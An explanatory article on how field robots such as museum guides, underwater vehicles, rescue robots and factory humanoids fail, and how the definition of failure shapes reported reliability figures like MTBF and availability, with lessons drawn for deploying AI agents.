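# Field robot failure records and what they predict about deploying AI agents in open worlds

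## Robots outside the laboratory: the background

A field robot is a robot that works outside a laboratory or a fenced factory cell, in surroundings its builders do not control. Examples include museum guides, driverless cars, rescue crawlers, underwater survey vehicles and household humanoids. Since the 1990s, engineers have logged how these robots fail. Companies now give AI models open-ended work with browsers, code and email, where nobody can list in advance what will come up. The robot logs may help predict how that work goes wrong.

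Most robots still work in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in service in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. Sales outside the factory are also growing, with professional service robots up 24 percent according to IFR's *Weltweiter Absatz professioneller Service-Roboter steigt um 24 Prozent*. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a service robot as one in personal or professional use "that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". This definition is based on the robot's purpose, but where the robot works matters more for studying failure.

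### What a field robot does

RHINO, an early and well-documented field robot, gave tours of the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days in 1997. *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers et al., 1999) describes 20 software modules that ran in parallel on three computers aboard the robot and two elsewhere in the building. The modules sensed, estimated the robot's position, planned and acted in a repeating cycle, which most field robots still follow under some degree of human supervision.

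RHINO sensed its surroundings with laser range finders, sonar, infrared sensors and touch-sensitive panels. From the laser and sonar readings the software estimated where the robot was, a step that engineers call localisation. It held a probability for every position and heading on its map, and after each new reading it applied Bayes' rule:

P(location | all readings) = α × P(new reading | location) × P(location | earlier readings)

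The constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. A location gains probability when the new reading is likely there, given the map. Robots never move exactly as commanded, so each motion command spreads the probability over a wider area.

The rule rests on the assumption that only the robot's location changes, which is false in a museum. More than a hundred visitors at a time sometimes surrounded RHINO and blocked most of its sensors. Burgard and colleagues concluded that the basic method would have failed there, and added a filter that kept only the readings that reduced uncertainty about the robot's location. With the filter, localisation worked even when people had corrupted more than half of the readings.

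A motion planner then searched the map for the best route to the next exhibit and revised the route when something blocked it. A collision-avoidance module set the steering and the speed, which could reach 80 centimetres per second. At that speed the robot was too heavy to stop immediately. The supervising team changed the batteries and corrected the map, while visitors in the museum and on the web chose the destinations.

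In about 47 hours of operation, RHINO travelled 18.6 kilometres and served all but six of 2,400 tour requests. It had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage. A localisation error caused one. The others came from hardware failures, usually because the team had not changed the batteries in time, and from omissions in the hand-made map. The result was impressive for 1997, but the run was short and the robot's builders were close by throughout.

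### What changes outside the factory

Engineers who set up a factory cell decide where the parts arrive, what the lighting is like and how far the arm can reach, but the builders of a museum robot control very little of this. In the Bonn museum where Burgard and colleagues ran their robot, many of the exhibits were in glass cases. Light-based sensors cannot detect glass, and sonar fails on it because it is smooth. Some exhibits stood on metal plates lower than the robot's lowest sensor. The team could draw these hazards into the map by hand, but visitors also moved the museum's stools. The team had previously worked mainly in office corridors, where sensors could easily detect the obstacles, and many of the assumptions behind that work did not hold in the museum.

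The second change is that people are nearby, whereas a fence keeps them away from most factory arms. In Bonn, they were the robot's customers, and many of them tried to "break the system". They blocked the robot's path for long periods, tried to drive it towards a staircase, and lined up to look like a wall to its sensors. None of these attempts succeeded, and the team concluded that a robot's safety must not depend on how its users behave.

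Field robots may also have to run for weeks without a restart. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, placed robots in a British security firm's offices and a Viennese care home, and aimed for 15 days of continuous operation in 2014. The longest run that year lasted seven days, and most of the failures were software crashes and deadlocks. In 2015, after changes to the software, one robot ran for 28 days against a target of 30. Some defects appear only in long runs. In a 49-day trial of an inspection robot, *AutoInspect* (2024) traced several interventions to a localisation bug that emerged once heat had built up and the processor had slowed itself down. *Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots*, a dissertation on a receptionist robot at the University of California San Diego, reports that service robots give flawless demonstrations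 under close supervision but often fail when they work alone for long periods.

Finally, robots need people to maintain them and to get them moving again when they stop. Factories have maintenance staff and a schedule. According to *Data-based robot maintenance*, a page by the large manufacturer ABB, factories conventionally service every robot once a year or after 20,000 operating hours. A robot in an office depends on passers-by. When a STRANDS robot bumped into something, a safety cut-off stopped its motors, and the software then displayed and spoke a request for someone to push it clear. Hawes and colleagues did not count such a push as the end of a run. A run ended only with an unrecoverable failure or unrequested help from an expert, meaning help that a user on site could not easily give. Bystanders can also end a run, as happened when a decorator switched one of the robots off. In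 other settings the helpers are specialists. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) noted that unmanned military systems needed many more repair and maintenance technicians than manned ones. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) describes robots that surveyed woodland with a safety operator present, who intervened briefly and only in some parts of each mission.

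### Open worlds and the limits of a design

Hawes and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the fact that nobody can anticipate every situation a service robot may face. Researchers call a setting whose possible situations cannot be listed in advance an open world. Chess, by contrast, is a closed world. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes closed worlds as those in which the kinds of entity, their properties, the available actions and the rules are all fixed and typically known to the player. In an open world, any of these may be partly unknown or may change.

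*NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, points out that developers can predict some of the novel situations in an open world but not others. It uses a definition from a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a situation is novel if it violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. The crowd in Bonn fits this definition well because it violated the assumption that only the robot's location changes. More training data helps but does not prepare an agent for every situation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that real environments contain countless scenarios that no one could design by hand and supply for training.

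One answer is to restrict where the machine may work. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as places, road types, speeds, weather and time of day. *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California by the driverless-car company Waymo, includes all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, as well as rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the roadway. Outside its permitted conditions, the car should bring itself to what the rules call a minimal risk condition, for example a safe stop. European law also requires this and makes the weather limits part of the vehicle's official approval, as TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* explains. But an operational design domain doesn't list the many events that can occur under the permitted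 conditions. For example, Waymo's domain includes a city street on a rainy night, where something may fall off a lorry.

RHINO's engineers wrote most of its behaviour by hand. Many newer robots instead run on a learned policy, a controller trained on data to turn sensor readings into actions. Agia's (2026) Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes the most common method, in which a neural network learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. One of the dissertation's policies tucks a chair under a table. Agia names two hazards of deploying such policies. The first is that errors can compound, because a slightly wrong movement leaves the robot in a position a little less like those in the demonstrations, where its next movement is likely to be worse. The second is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was built, trained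 or tested on and those it meets in use.

*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) measured distribution shift in simulated household tasks. With clear camera images, a learned policy succeeded in 73.8 percent of attempts. When the experimenters blurred the images in three steps and changed nothing else, success fell to 55 percent, then 22.5 percent, then zero. Moving the robot's starting position had a smaller effect. Success dropped by 26 percentage points at the largest displacement, and the drop at the smallest was within the range of chance. The exact numbers will not transfer to other robots because they come from one policy in simulation, but blur from a dirty lens is common in kitchens. Larger models still have trouble with distribution shift. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) reports that current robot models handle many new objects and scenes but still degrade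 under distribution shift once deployed.

### Who or what is in control

A robot that appears to cope with an open world may be teleoperated, meaning that a person controls it from a distance. NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, is a current example. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that operators would control it at first, which raised doubts about the privacy of its owners. By October it was on sale for $20,000 and worked under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to the Russian magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The amount of human control varies. RHINO's web visitors, for example, only picked an exhibit, and the software drove the robot. This difference matters a great deal when reading a failure record, because a task that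 an operator completed remotely is no evidence that the robot could have done it alone.

A software agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and email. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix a fault in a payment system. The model opens files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and the programmer may or may not check each change. This resembles the robot's cycle of sensing, planning and acting under supervision, but the agent has no body and works among other people's programs, accounts and documents.

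### Two failure rates that do not match

Makers of industrial robots quote a mean time between failures (MTBF), the operating time divided by the number of failures, of 40,000 to 100,000 hours, according to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019). The upper figure is more than eleven years of continuous operation. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) found an MTBF of between 6 and 20 hours for ground robots in the field. These robots served in urban search and rescue and in military scenarios, according to *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004). The MTBF quoted for industrial robots is at least 2,000 times as long.

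But the two figures measure different things. The manufacturer's figure is for the arm, while factory operators care about the whole cell, which also contains conveyors, sensors and tools. Sickler cites data from more than 400 factories in which a cell stopped every 87 minutes on average. About 80 percent of the stops had nothing to do with the robot. If the rest did, a robot-related stop occurred roughly every seven hours, which is within Carlson's range for the field. This calculation is rough and uses second-hand figures, and Sickler runs a company that sells robot monitoring. Even so, it suggests that much of the gap comes from how people define failure. Carlson likewise notes that the field figure varies with the criteria for failure.

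Testing and servicing also raise the factory number. ANSI's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1992) sets out tests for finding and correcting early failures before manufacturers ship a robot, so customers never count them. Regular servicing prevents other failures. The comparison therefore cannot show that the open world is thousands of times harder on a machine than a factory.

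### The records and their biases

Most of the evidence on field robots comes from five kinds of record, usually written by people with a stake in the result. Research logs are the most detailed, but the robots' builders decide what to count. *AutoInspect* gives 78 hours between interventions after excluding 12 of 25 interventions as minor, and the forest survey counted all of an operator's commands within ten seconds as one intervention. Competition reports compare many teams on the same course, but the runs are short and teams could rehearse the tasks. Dive reports, which crews write after each mission of an underwater vehicle, include the uneventful missions that other records omit, but when a vehicle fails to surface, its log is usually lost too and the crew has to infer the cause. Regulators' files carry legal weight, but they contain only what the rules require, and companies often write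 them themselves, as Waymo did in California. Company statements are the most selective, since the company chooses both the figure and its definition. Flattering figures can also arise without a commercial motive. When *Results of the Survey* (2017) asked roboticists for their systems' mean time between failures, the higher answers included idle time, although the question had told them to count only operating time.

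These records mix failures that come from having a body with failures that come from acting in an open world. RHINO hit things because its batteries had run down, and a software agent has no batteries. But RHINO also had to cope with an incomplete map, furniture that moved and visitors who wanted to see it fail, and each of these has a plausible counterpart in an office's files and email.

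## What counts as a failure, and how a failure rate is worked out

Sentry is an autonomous underwater vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses for deep-sea surveys. On its 510th dive, it carried an external methane sensor that created more drag on one side than the other, and the vehicle became hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. Its survey lines wandered, but it covered every planned height above the seabed and the crew recovered it on time. Thierauf and Scheutz quote the crew's report of this dive in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, their 2026 analysis of how Sentry fails.

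Whether dive 510 failed depends on how failure is defined. A fault is a defect or condition that can lead to a failure, in this case the uneven drag. A failure event is any departure from the planned behaviour, such as the wandering lines. A mission failure means the robot did not accomplish its task, which was not the case on dive 510. The crew decided to keep later surveys at or below 0.6 metres per second, which deals with the wandering but leaves the uneven drag in place.

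One fault can cause many failure events, or none for a long time. Thierauf and Scheutz have a separate category, "degradative", for problems that have not yet visibly changed what the robot does. For example, a vehicle that follows its lines poorly uses more battery, which does no harm until it runs short of power late in the mission. Korodi and Dragomir use "fault" differently. In *Correcting Odometry Errors for Mobile Robots Using Image Processing*, an error becomes a fault only once it has left the robot unable to do its task, so the fault comes at the end of the chain of events instead of the beginning.

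### MTBF, availability and the chance of no failure

The usual measure in robotics is MTBF, the operating time divided by the number of failures. A robot that works for 100 hours and fails five times has an MTBF of 20 hours. This figure ignores how long the robot is out of action each time. Availability, the share of the time it is needed that a system is fit to work, takes the repairs into account:

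availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + mean time to repair)

If staff can restart the robot in six minutes, an MTBF of 20 hours gives an availability of 99.5 percent. If the robot waits five hours for a technician, availability drops to 80 percent. Korodi and Dragomir say mobile robots have low availability because their MTBF is around 17.5 hours, but that conclusion also depends on the repair time.

Nobody can reach Sentry to repair it during a dive, so its crew needs to know how likely it is to get through the dive without a failure. The simplest calculation assumes that the robot is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has been running. Divide a period t into n short intervals. The chance of a failure in each interval is t ÷ (n × MTBF), and the chance of getting through all of them is one minus that number, multiplied by itself n times. As the intervals get shorter, the result approaches

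P(no failure in time t) = exp(−t ÷ MTBF)

The exponential distribution is the only one with a constant failure rate, according to NIST, the US standards institute. Under this distribution, a robot's chance of working for time t without a failure is exp(−t/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures. A robot with an MTBF of 20 hours has a chance of exp(−1), or about 37 percent, of working for 20 hours without a failure, so it will usually fail sooner. Its chance of finishing a two-hour job without a failure is about 90 percent.

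### One log, several failure rates

Eleven tour-guide robots called RoboX worked at Expo.02, the Swiss national exhibition, from May to October 2002. BlueBotics, a spin-off from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, built them. Between six and eleven ran each day in a hall of about 320 square metres, and over 159 days they met 686,405 visitors. Each robot had one computer for navigation and another for interaction (speech, face and buttons). Tomatis, Terrien and colleagues report 13,313 hours of operation for the whole fleet in *Designing a Secure and Robust Mobile Interacting Robot for the Long Term*.

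The team defined a failure as any problem that required a person to intervene. A critical failure stopped the robot until someone came, while an uncritical one let the tour go on, as when a robot stopped sending pictures to its supervisor. The team did not count presses of the emergency button, which visitors could both press and release, or cases where a robot stopped too close to an object and staff could push it clear by hand. Such blockages were hard to log, according to an interim report in the workshop proceedings *Robots in Exhibitions* (2002). The log therefore understates how often the robots needed help, by an unknown amount.

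Tomatis and colleagues counted 4,378 failures for the whole robot, of which 4,086 were critical. For the mobile platform alone, without the interaction computer, they counted 1,141 failures, of which 870 were critical. The table divides the 13,313 hours by each count and applies the exponential formula to an 11-hour opening day.

| What counts as a failure | Failures | Hours between failures | Chance of an 11-hour day without one |
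|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure, whole robot | 4,378 | 3.0 | 3% |
| Critical failure, whole robot | 4,086 | 3.3 | 3% |
| Any failure, mobile platform only | 1,141 | 11.7 | 39% |
| Critical failure, mobile platform only | 870 | 15.3 | 49% |
| Critical failure of the navigation computer | 694 | 19.2 | 56% |
| Error in the navigation software | 190 | 70.1 | 85% |

The highest figure is 23 times the lowest for the same robots and hours, but each is correct for its own definition of failure. A visitor would care about the first two rows, because a tour guide that has stopped talking is no use even if it can still drive. A programmer who maintains the navigation software would care about the last row.

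The count also treats all critical failures alike. The interaction computer caused 3,216 of them, and the typical remedy was a double-click to restart a program. Changing a motor amplifier was a much larger repair, but staff had to do it only five times in five months. With repairs as quick as a double-click, the robots could have had high availability despite their short MTBF, but somebody had to be there to make the repairs. Tomatis and colleagues put the workload after the third week at about 25 interventions a day for ten robots. Siegwart, Arras and colleagues, in *Design, Implementation and Exploitation of a New Fully Autonomous Tour Guide Robot*, give nearly the same MTBF for that period, 4.6 hours, but describe it as about one problem per robot per day. An MTBF of 4.6 hours means 2.4 problems per robot in an 11-hour day, which agrees with the figure of 25 a day for ten robots.

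### Whether to exclude the lost robots

Most of the difference between the last two rows of the table comes from how the team treated 504 cases in which a robot got lost. A RoboX estimated its position from the turning of its wheels (odometry) and corrected the estimate with its laser scanners and a camera. Staff were supposed to flip a switch to disconnect the motors before pushing a robot by hand, but visitors and untrained staff often moved robots without using it. This caused larger odometry errors than the localisation software allowed for, so the software could no longer determine the robot's position. Tomatis and colleagues conclude that these were not software failures, because the people had broken the assumptions the system relied on.

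This exclusion is fair if the goal is to find bugs. The code ran as written, so a programmer who searched it for the cause of a lost robot would find nothing to correct.

This exclusion is unfair if the question is how the robots coped with the public. The team's own specification called for highly reliable navigation in unmodified surroundings crowded with hundreds of people, some of whom would push the robots. The localisation method was also supposed to handle such cases. It could generate several guesses about the robot's position and test them against the map, and Siegwart and colleagues wrote that "The robot cannot get lost anymore, as it was possible before". The robots probably caused some of the pushing themselves, because a robot that stopped too close to an object needed a push to get going again. The log did not count these pushes, and the 70.1-hour figure also leaves out cases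 where the person pushing forgot the switch and the robot got lost.

The interim report in *Robots in Exhibitions* covers the first 64 days, in which the navigation computers had 163 critical failures in 5,293 hours. Seventeen came on day 50, and the team traced them to a new member of staff who had not been using the switch, so by mid-July they knew why robots got lost. Subtracting the interim count from the final one leaves 531 critical failures in the remaining 8,020 hours, about twice the earlier rate. Even if all 163 early failures were lost robots, at least 341 of the 504 lost cases happened after the team knew the cause. These figures assume that the team counted in the same way throughout. The team could not fix this cause as they would a bug, because new visitors filled the hall every day.

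### Many failure events, few failed missions

Sentry's records can be used to compare failure events with mission failures directly. After each dive, the operators write a short account of its goals, what happened and why it ended. Thierauf and Scheutz analysed 445 dives, numbered between 300 and 750, covering about 5,400 hours of operation and more than 12,000 kilometres. In 253 dives nothing went wrong. In 168, or 37.8 percent, something departed from the plan but Sentry completed the mission. The remaining 24 missions failed. So 43.1 percent of dives had a failure event, but 94.6 percent of all dives achieved their main scientific objectives.

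These counts give very different failure rates. There was one mission failure for every 225 hours of operation. Dividing the hours by the 192 dives with a failure event gives an MTBF of 28 hours, but this is too long because some dives probably had more than one event. The exponential formula gives a rough correction. The average dive lasted 12.1 hours and 56.9 percent of dives had no event, which is the percentage expected with an MTBF of about 21.5 hours. The correction treats all dives as equally long, which they were not.

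The success rate measures the performance of Sentry and its crew together. Thierauf and Scheutz credit both the onboard software and the operators with resolving problems safely, but do not report how many missions would have failed without the operators. Some failure events had little to do with the vehicle, such as bad weather that forced a change of plan before launch and missions that ran out of time because of the ship's schedule.

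To avoid sorting the reports by hand, Thierauf and Scheutz used a script to extract the written account from each one. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, then answered a fixed set of questions about each account, starting with whether the mission met its goals. If something had failed, the models also classified the cause as hardware, software, environment or human error, and identified when the failure occurred, whether it was constant or intermittent, and what effect it had. Their answers matched fully on 264 of 387 multi-step classifications (68 percent), and the researchers decided the other 123 themselves.

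When GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about whether a dive succeeded, GPT-4o always labelled it a failure and Claude a success. Claude's label was correct every time, because the prompt was about the mission's goals and the dive had met them despite a problem. GPT-4o's labels alone would therefore have made Sentry appear to fail far more missions than it did. But the researchers also wanted to count failure events, and Claude's labels hid many problems that the crew or software had fixed. So they asked Claude whether each of the disputed dives included a deviation from the original mission, and counted it as a failure event if it did.

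People checked the classifications only where the models disagreed, so any mistake they both made is still in the data. Two models that read the same ambiguous sentence may well misread it in the same way. The models also depended on what the operators chose to write down.

### When the failure rate is not constant

The exponential formula applies only when the failure rate is constant, and the RoboX robots' rate was not. Because of development delays, their software was still being tested when the exhibition opened. The interaction software was very unstable, mainly because of errors in how it handled its list of tasks. Tomatis and colleagues give an MTBF for the whole robot of 1.41 hours in the first three weeks and 4.61 hours from the fourth week on, so the overall average of 3.3 hours describes neither period. A robot's chance of getting through an 11-hour day without a critical failure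 was about one in 2,400 at the earlier rate and about 9 percent at the later one.

Engineers call this kind of improvement reliability growth. It happens because people find faults as the system runs and then remove them. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the early gains are large. In the RoboX log, the MTBF improved fastest in the first four weeks, and the interim report describes the errors that remained in July as rare but harder to find.

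Some faults appeared only late. In the fifth week, after the robots had been working seven days a week for a month, heat in the exhibition hall caused the laser scanners to fail. Nobody had foreseen that a scanner might stop sending new data without raising an alarm. The collision-avoidance software kept receiving the last scan from before the failure, and the robot drove into the next object it met. The team then added the scanners to the components that a safety program monitored. Tomatis and colleagues report that other errors first appeared after one or two months, and they doubt that a smaller project could have found them.

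The growth did not continue steadily either. The interim report gives an MTBF of about seven hours for the whole robot in mid-July. But subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 2,217 critical failures in 8,020 hours, or one every 3.6 hours. The lost robots explain part of the decline. The rest suggests that the seven-hour MTBF lasted only for a few good weeks. Korodi and Dragomir relied on the interim report, so they cite seven hours as the MTBF that the RoboX robots reached.

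The age of the software may matter as much as the age of the robot. The navigation software had been in development for more than four years, while the team started the interaction software for this exhibition in late 2000. Over the five months, the navigation software had 190 errors, and the interaction computer had about 17 times as many critical failures. Tomatis and colleagues attribute the difference to experience and to the navigation computer's operating system, which its developers had designed for robustness and safety, but the two effects can't be separated using the log.

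Reliability engineers often draw the failure rate over a machine's life as a "bathtub curve", which starts high, falls to a long flat stretch, and rises again as parts wear out. NIST notes that the exponential distribution models the flat stretch, where most systems spend most of their lives. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560*, a guide to the reliability of ageing equipment, leaves out the early part of the curve because the equipment it covers is already mature. Many field robots, however, are prototypes whose builders may rewrite the software every few weeks, so a large part of their recorded history comes from the early part of the curve, where the exponential distribution fits worst.

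The rate can also vary without any trend. In the *AutoInspect* trial, interventions tended to cluster, probably because one configuration or hardware problem caused several failures in a row. A constant rate implies independent failures. When failures cluster, a robot has more trouble-free days and more very bad days than the formula predicts, and an average is little help in deciding how many staff to have on hand. Operating conditions, such as the heat at Expo.02, also affect the rate. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) proposed a version of the mean time to failure that depends on operating conditions, and used it to predict whether a robot would complete its mission.

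### The Mobot robots

The best long-run figures among early museum robots come from the company Mobot. *The Mobot Museum Robot Installations* (Nourbakhsh, Kunz and Willeke, 2003) describes four robots that worked in public spaces over five years and together accumulated more than seven years of operation. Nourbakhsh's workshop version, in *Robots in Exhibitions*, gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of between 72 and 216 hours for three of them, Chips, Sweetlips and Joe Historybot, which guided visitors in two Pittsburgh museums, although later papers attribute that range to all four.

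Chips started work among the dinosaur skeletons in May 1998. At first it paged for help as soon as it detected a failure. The engineers then changed the software so that it checked the result of every task, reset the device if the task had failed, and tried again. For example, if the battery voltage did not rise after the robot plugged itself in, the robot backed out and repeated the manoeuvre. This often worked because conditions were never exactly the same twice. Nourbakhsh was surprised by how much this simple method reduced the failure rate.

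Part of that reduction comes from a change in what people count. A robot that misses the socket and succeeds on the second try has still had a failure event, but an MTBF based on calls for help leaves it out because the robot no longer needs a person. Fewer calls for help are real progress for the museum, which pays the staff, but they are a weaker measure of how often the robot's surroundings cause it to fail.

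After about two years, the robots could detect nearly all of their own failures. The failures that still occurred had scattered causes, such as a tyre or a light bulb, and Nourbakhsh found that keeping the MTBF above 216 hours took great effort. A constant failure rate is a reasonable model for scattered failures like these.

RoboX's figure of 3.3 hours is much lower, but the difference is hard to interpret. Tomatis and colleagues note that the Mobot robots navigated by artificial landmarks and that most kept to safe routes fixed in advance, whereas RoboX moved freely through an unmodified hall. Sweetlips worked in a part of its museum that had very few visitors. Nourbakhsh also does not state whether the hours include nights on the charger. They may, since 72 and 216 hours are both whole numbers of days. If so, the figures for opening hours alone would be much lower.

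### Hours, kilometres, missions and attempts

Any failure rate based on hours depends on whether idle time is counted. The RoboX robots were switched on for 13,313 hours but moved for only 9,415. Counting only the hours of movement cuts the mean time between critical failures of the mobile platform from 15.3 hours to 10.8. Idle time may also explain why the MTBF estimates in *Results of the Survey* fell into two groups, one from minutes to a few hours and the other from days to weeks. Some respondents may instead have worked on more mature systems, but the survey had no data to decide between these explanations.

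Robots compare differently when failure rates are worked out by distance. The RoboX platform had a critical failure every 3.8 kilometres, while Sentry had a dive with a failure event about every 62 kilometres, which is about 16 times as far. Measured by hours, Sentry did less than twice as well, at 28 hours against 15.3. The two definitions of failure differ, but that affects both comparisons equally. The results diverge because Sentry covers about nine times as much ground per hour. Distance is a sensible basis when moving is what exposes a robot to trouble, as it is for a car, but it suits a museum guide robot less well, because much of that robot's trouble happens while it is standing still in a crowd.

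Fleet totals can also hide how long one robot can keep going. Hawes and colleagues compare their own 28-day run with the CoBots, four robots that covered 1,006 kilometres in 1,279.5 hours of autonomous operation. Those hours were spread over three years and 3,199 separate runs, averaging 23 minutes each. The robots could not recharge themselves, so even their longest run would have lasted only hours, too short to expose defects that take days to appear.

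A success rate per mission depends on how long the missions are. Sentry completed 94.6 percent of dives that averaged 12 hours. If its operators had split each dive into two equal dives, Sentry would have completed about 97.3 percent of them at a constant hourly rate of mission failure, without any improvement to the vehicle. Task completion rates are therefore hard to compare unless the tasks are similar in length and difficulty.

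Korodi and Dragomir list several published MTBFs together, including 17.5 hours for a robot that people controlled over the internet, 19.5 hours from Carlson's early work, and the figures for RoboX and Mobot. These MTBFs use different definitions and are based on very different amounts of data. The 17.5-hour figure comes from a 140-hour test, which implies eight failures. With so few failures, the true MTBF could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 41 hours, even if the failure rate was constant.

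Researchers who work with learned policies usually count attempts. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run in which 96 robots made 9,834 attempts, and sorts these into successes, failed trials and system errors. In a failed trial the robot tried the task and did not manage it, while in a system error its equipment or software broke down. The run also had 30 fault incidents on 22 of the robots, or about one for every 330 attempts. An average across the robots hides large differences, since two succeeded in most of their attempts and two others failed in most of theirs. Counting attempts also leaves out the time between them, when people reset the workspace.

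## Hardware, power and network failures

### Rescue and military robots

*Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covers two years of failure data from thirteen robots, which included seven models from three manufacturers and worked in a variety of environments. Their mean time between failures averaged 8 hours. At a constant failure rate, such a robot has a 61 percent chance of completing a four-hour search without a failure. Availability was below 50 percent. Among the field robots, the platform (the vehicle itself) caused 42 percent of failures and the control system 29 percent.

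A year later, Carlson and colleagues extended the data to 15 robots and three years. The MTBF had tripled to 24 hours, but availability was still only 54 percent. By the usual formula for availability, a failure must have put a robot out of action for about 20 hours on average, including any wait for parts or staff. The researchers warned that the times between failures and the repair times varied too widely for the averages to reliably predict future failures.

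The range of 6 to 20 hours for field robots comes from *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), which combined ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) covering 15 models. One study was the two-year log of thirteen robots. Another covered the rescue response at the World Trade Center, where the robots had limited time to work. The other eight were field tests by an evaluation office at Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base. In one of these, the 1997 PANTHER study, the testers recorded 35 failures in 32 days.

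Carlson and Murphy classified each failure by its cause (physical or human), its impact and whether people could repair it in the field. Carlson applied the scheme to 44 examples from 13 studies and divided human failures into slips and mistakes. Slips, in which the operator intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, were more common than mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong.

In one study, 94 percent of the failures stopped the robot's task until someone made the repair. In two others, people could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. The third that they couldn't repair there probably accounts for much of the low availability. If crews fixed two-thirds of failures in half an hour each and the rest took 60 hours each in a workshop, the average repair would take about 20 hours.

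### Why the leading cause differed between studies

Effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on objects, such as tracks, wheels and grippers) caused 50 percent of the failures in one of the ten studies. In another, the control system caused 54 percent. The robots and their jobs differed, which probably explains much of the difference in causes. Driving over rubble strains tracks and joints, while a prototype on easy ground is more likely to stop because of its software. Carlson and Murphy listed unstable control systems and platforms designed for a narrow range of conditions among the common causes of failure.

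The numbers of failures were also small. In a study with 35 failures, if the true share of one type were 50 percent, chance alone could put the observed share anywhere between about a third and two-thirds. The results also depend on how researchers classify failures. When a track comes off in a sharp turn, one engineer may blame the track and another the steering software. In the follow-up by Carlson and colleagues, the control system became the most common source of failures, at 32 percent, ahead of the mechanical platform. But the follow-up also introduced the new taxonomy, so some of the change may come from relabelling. The percentages from one robot are therefore a poor guide to what will break first on another.

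Radio problems were also common. Operators drove many of these robots by watching video from an onboard camera, but the wireless link often lacked the bandwidth to carry it. The link's range was also limited, especially in cities. When operators could not see where a robot was going, it was of little use even if the rest of it worked.

### Failures that take time to appear

Engineers who logged one mobile robot for 34 months found that the causes of its failures were much more concentrated. Tyres and encoders (sensors that measure how far a wheel has turned) accounted for 73.8 percent of all failures. The encoders were the least reliable component and the battery the most. The time between failures ranged from 5 hours to 2,128 hours, or almost 89 days of continuous operation, so a month-long test could easily have recorded no failures.

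Tyres and encoders turn with every metre the robot drives, so they wear out. For parts like these, engineers often replace the exponential formula with the Weibull distribution:

P(no failure by time t) = exp(−(t ÷ η)^β)

Here η is the time by which 63 percent of the parts have failed, and β sets how the failure rate changes with use. If β is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to the exponential one. If β is greater than 1, the rate rises as the part ages.

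Testing many copies briefly can reveal rare defects, but it is a poor way to find wear. Suppose a robot hand has an η of 400,000 grasps, and its maker tests 40 new hands for 10,000 grasps each, or 400,000 grasps in total. If the failure rate is constant, the maker should expect about one failure. If β is 3, the chance of seeing any failure is less than one in a thousand. In either case, a single hand tested for 400,000 grasps would have a 63 percent chance of failing.

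Heat, vibration and bending also do damage gradually. A motor needs time to warm the parts around it, so a ten-minute demonstration may end before those parts reach their working temperature. Repeated heating and cooling makes the materials on a circuit board expand and shrink by different amounts, which can crack the soldered joints over weeks. The RoboX laser scanners, for instance, failed in the heat only after a month of daily work.

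Vibration loosens screws and wears the contacts inside connectors until the signal drops out intermittently. These connector faults are hard to trace because the connection may work again as soon as a technician touches it. Each time a joint moves, it bends the cables that cross it, and their strands break one by one. Batteries lose capacity as they age. An old battery can pass a short test on a full charge but fail to supply enough voltage late in a shift when several motors draw current at once.

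### Humanoid robots in factories

Humanoid robots have many joints in a small space, and in 2025 companies began to run them for whole shifts. The American company Figure AI deployed its second model, Figure 02, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, it loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

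Figure 02's forearm failed more than any other part. It had to fit three degrees of freedom into a tight space and get rid of its own heat, and it held a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* also attributes the forearm's weakness to heat. For the next model, Figure 03, the engineers removed the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist's motor controller directly to the main computer, which leaves fewer parts to overheat or break.

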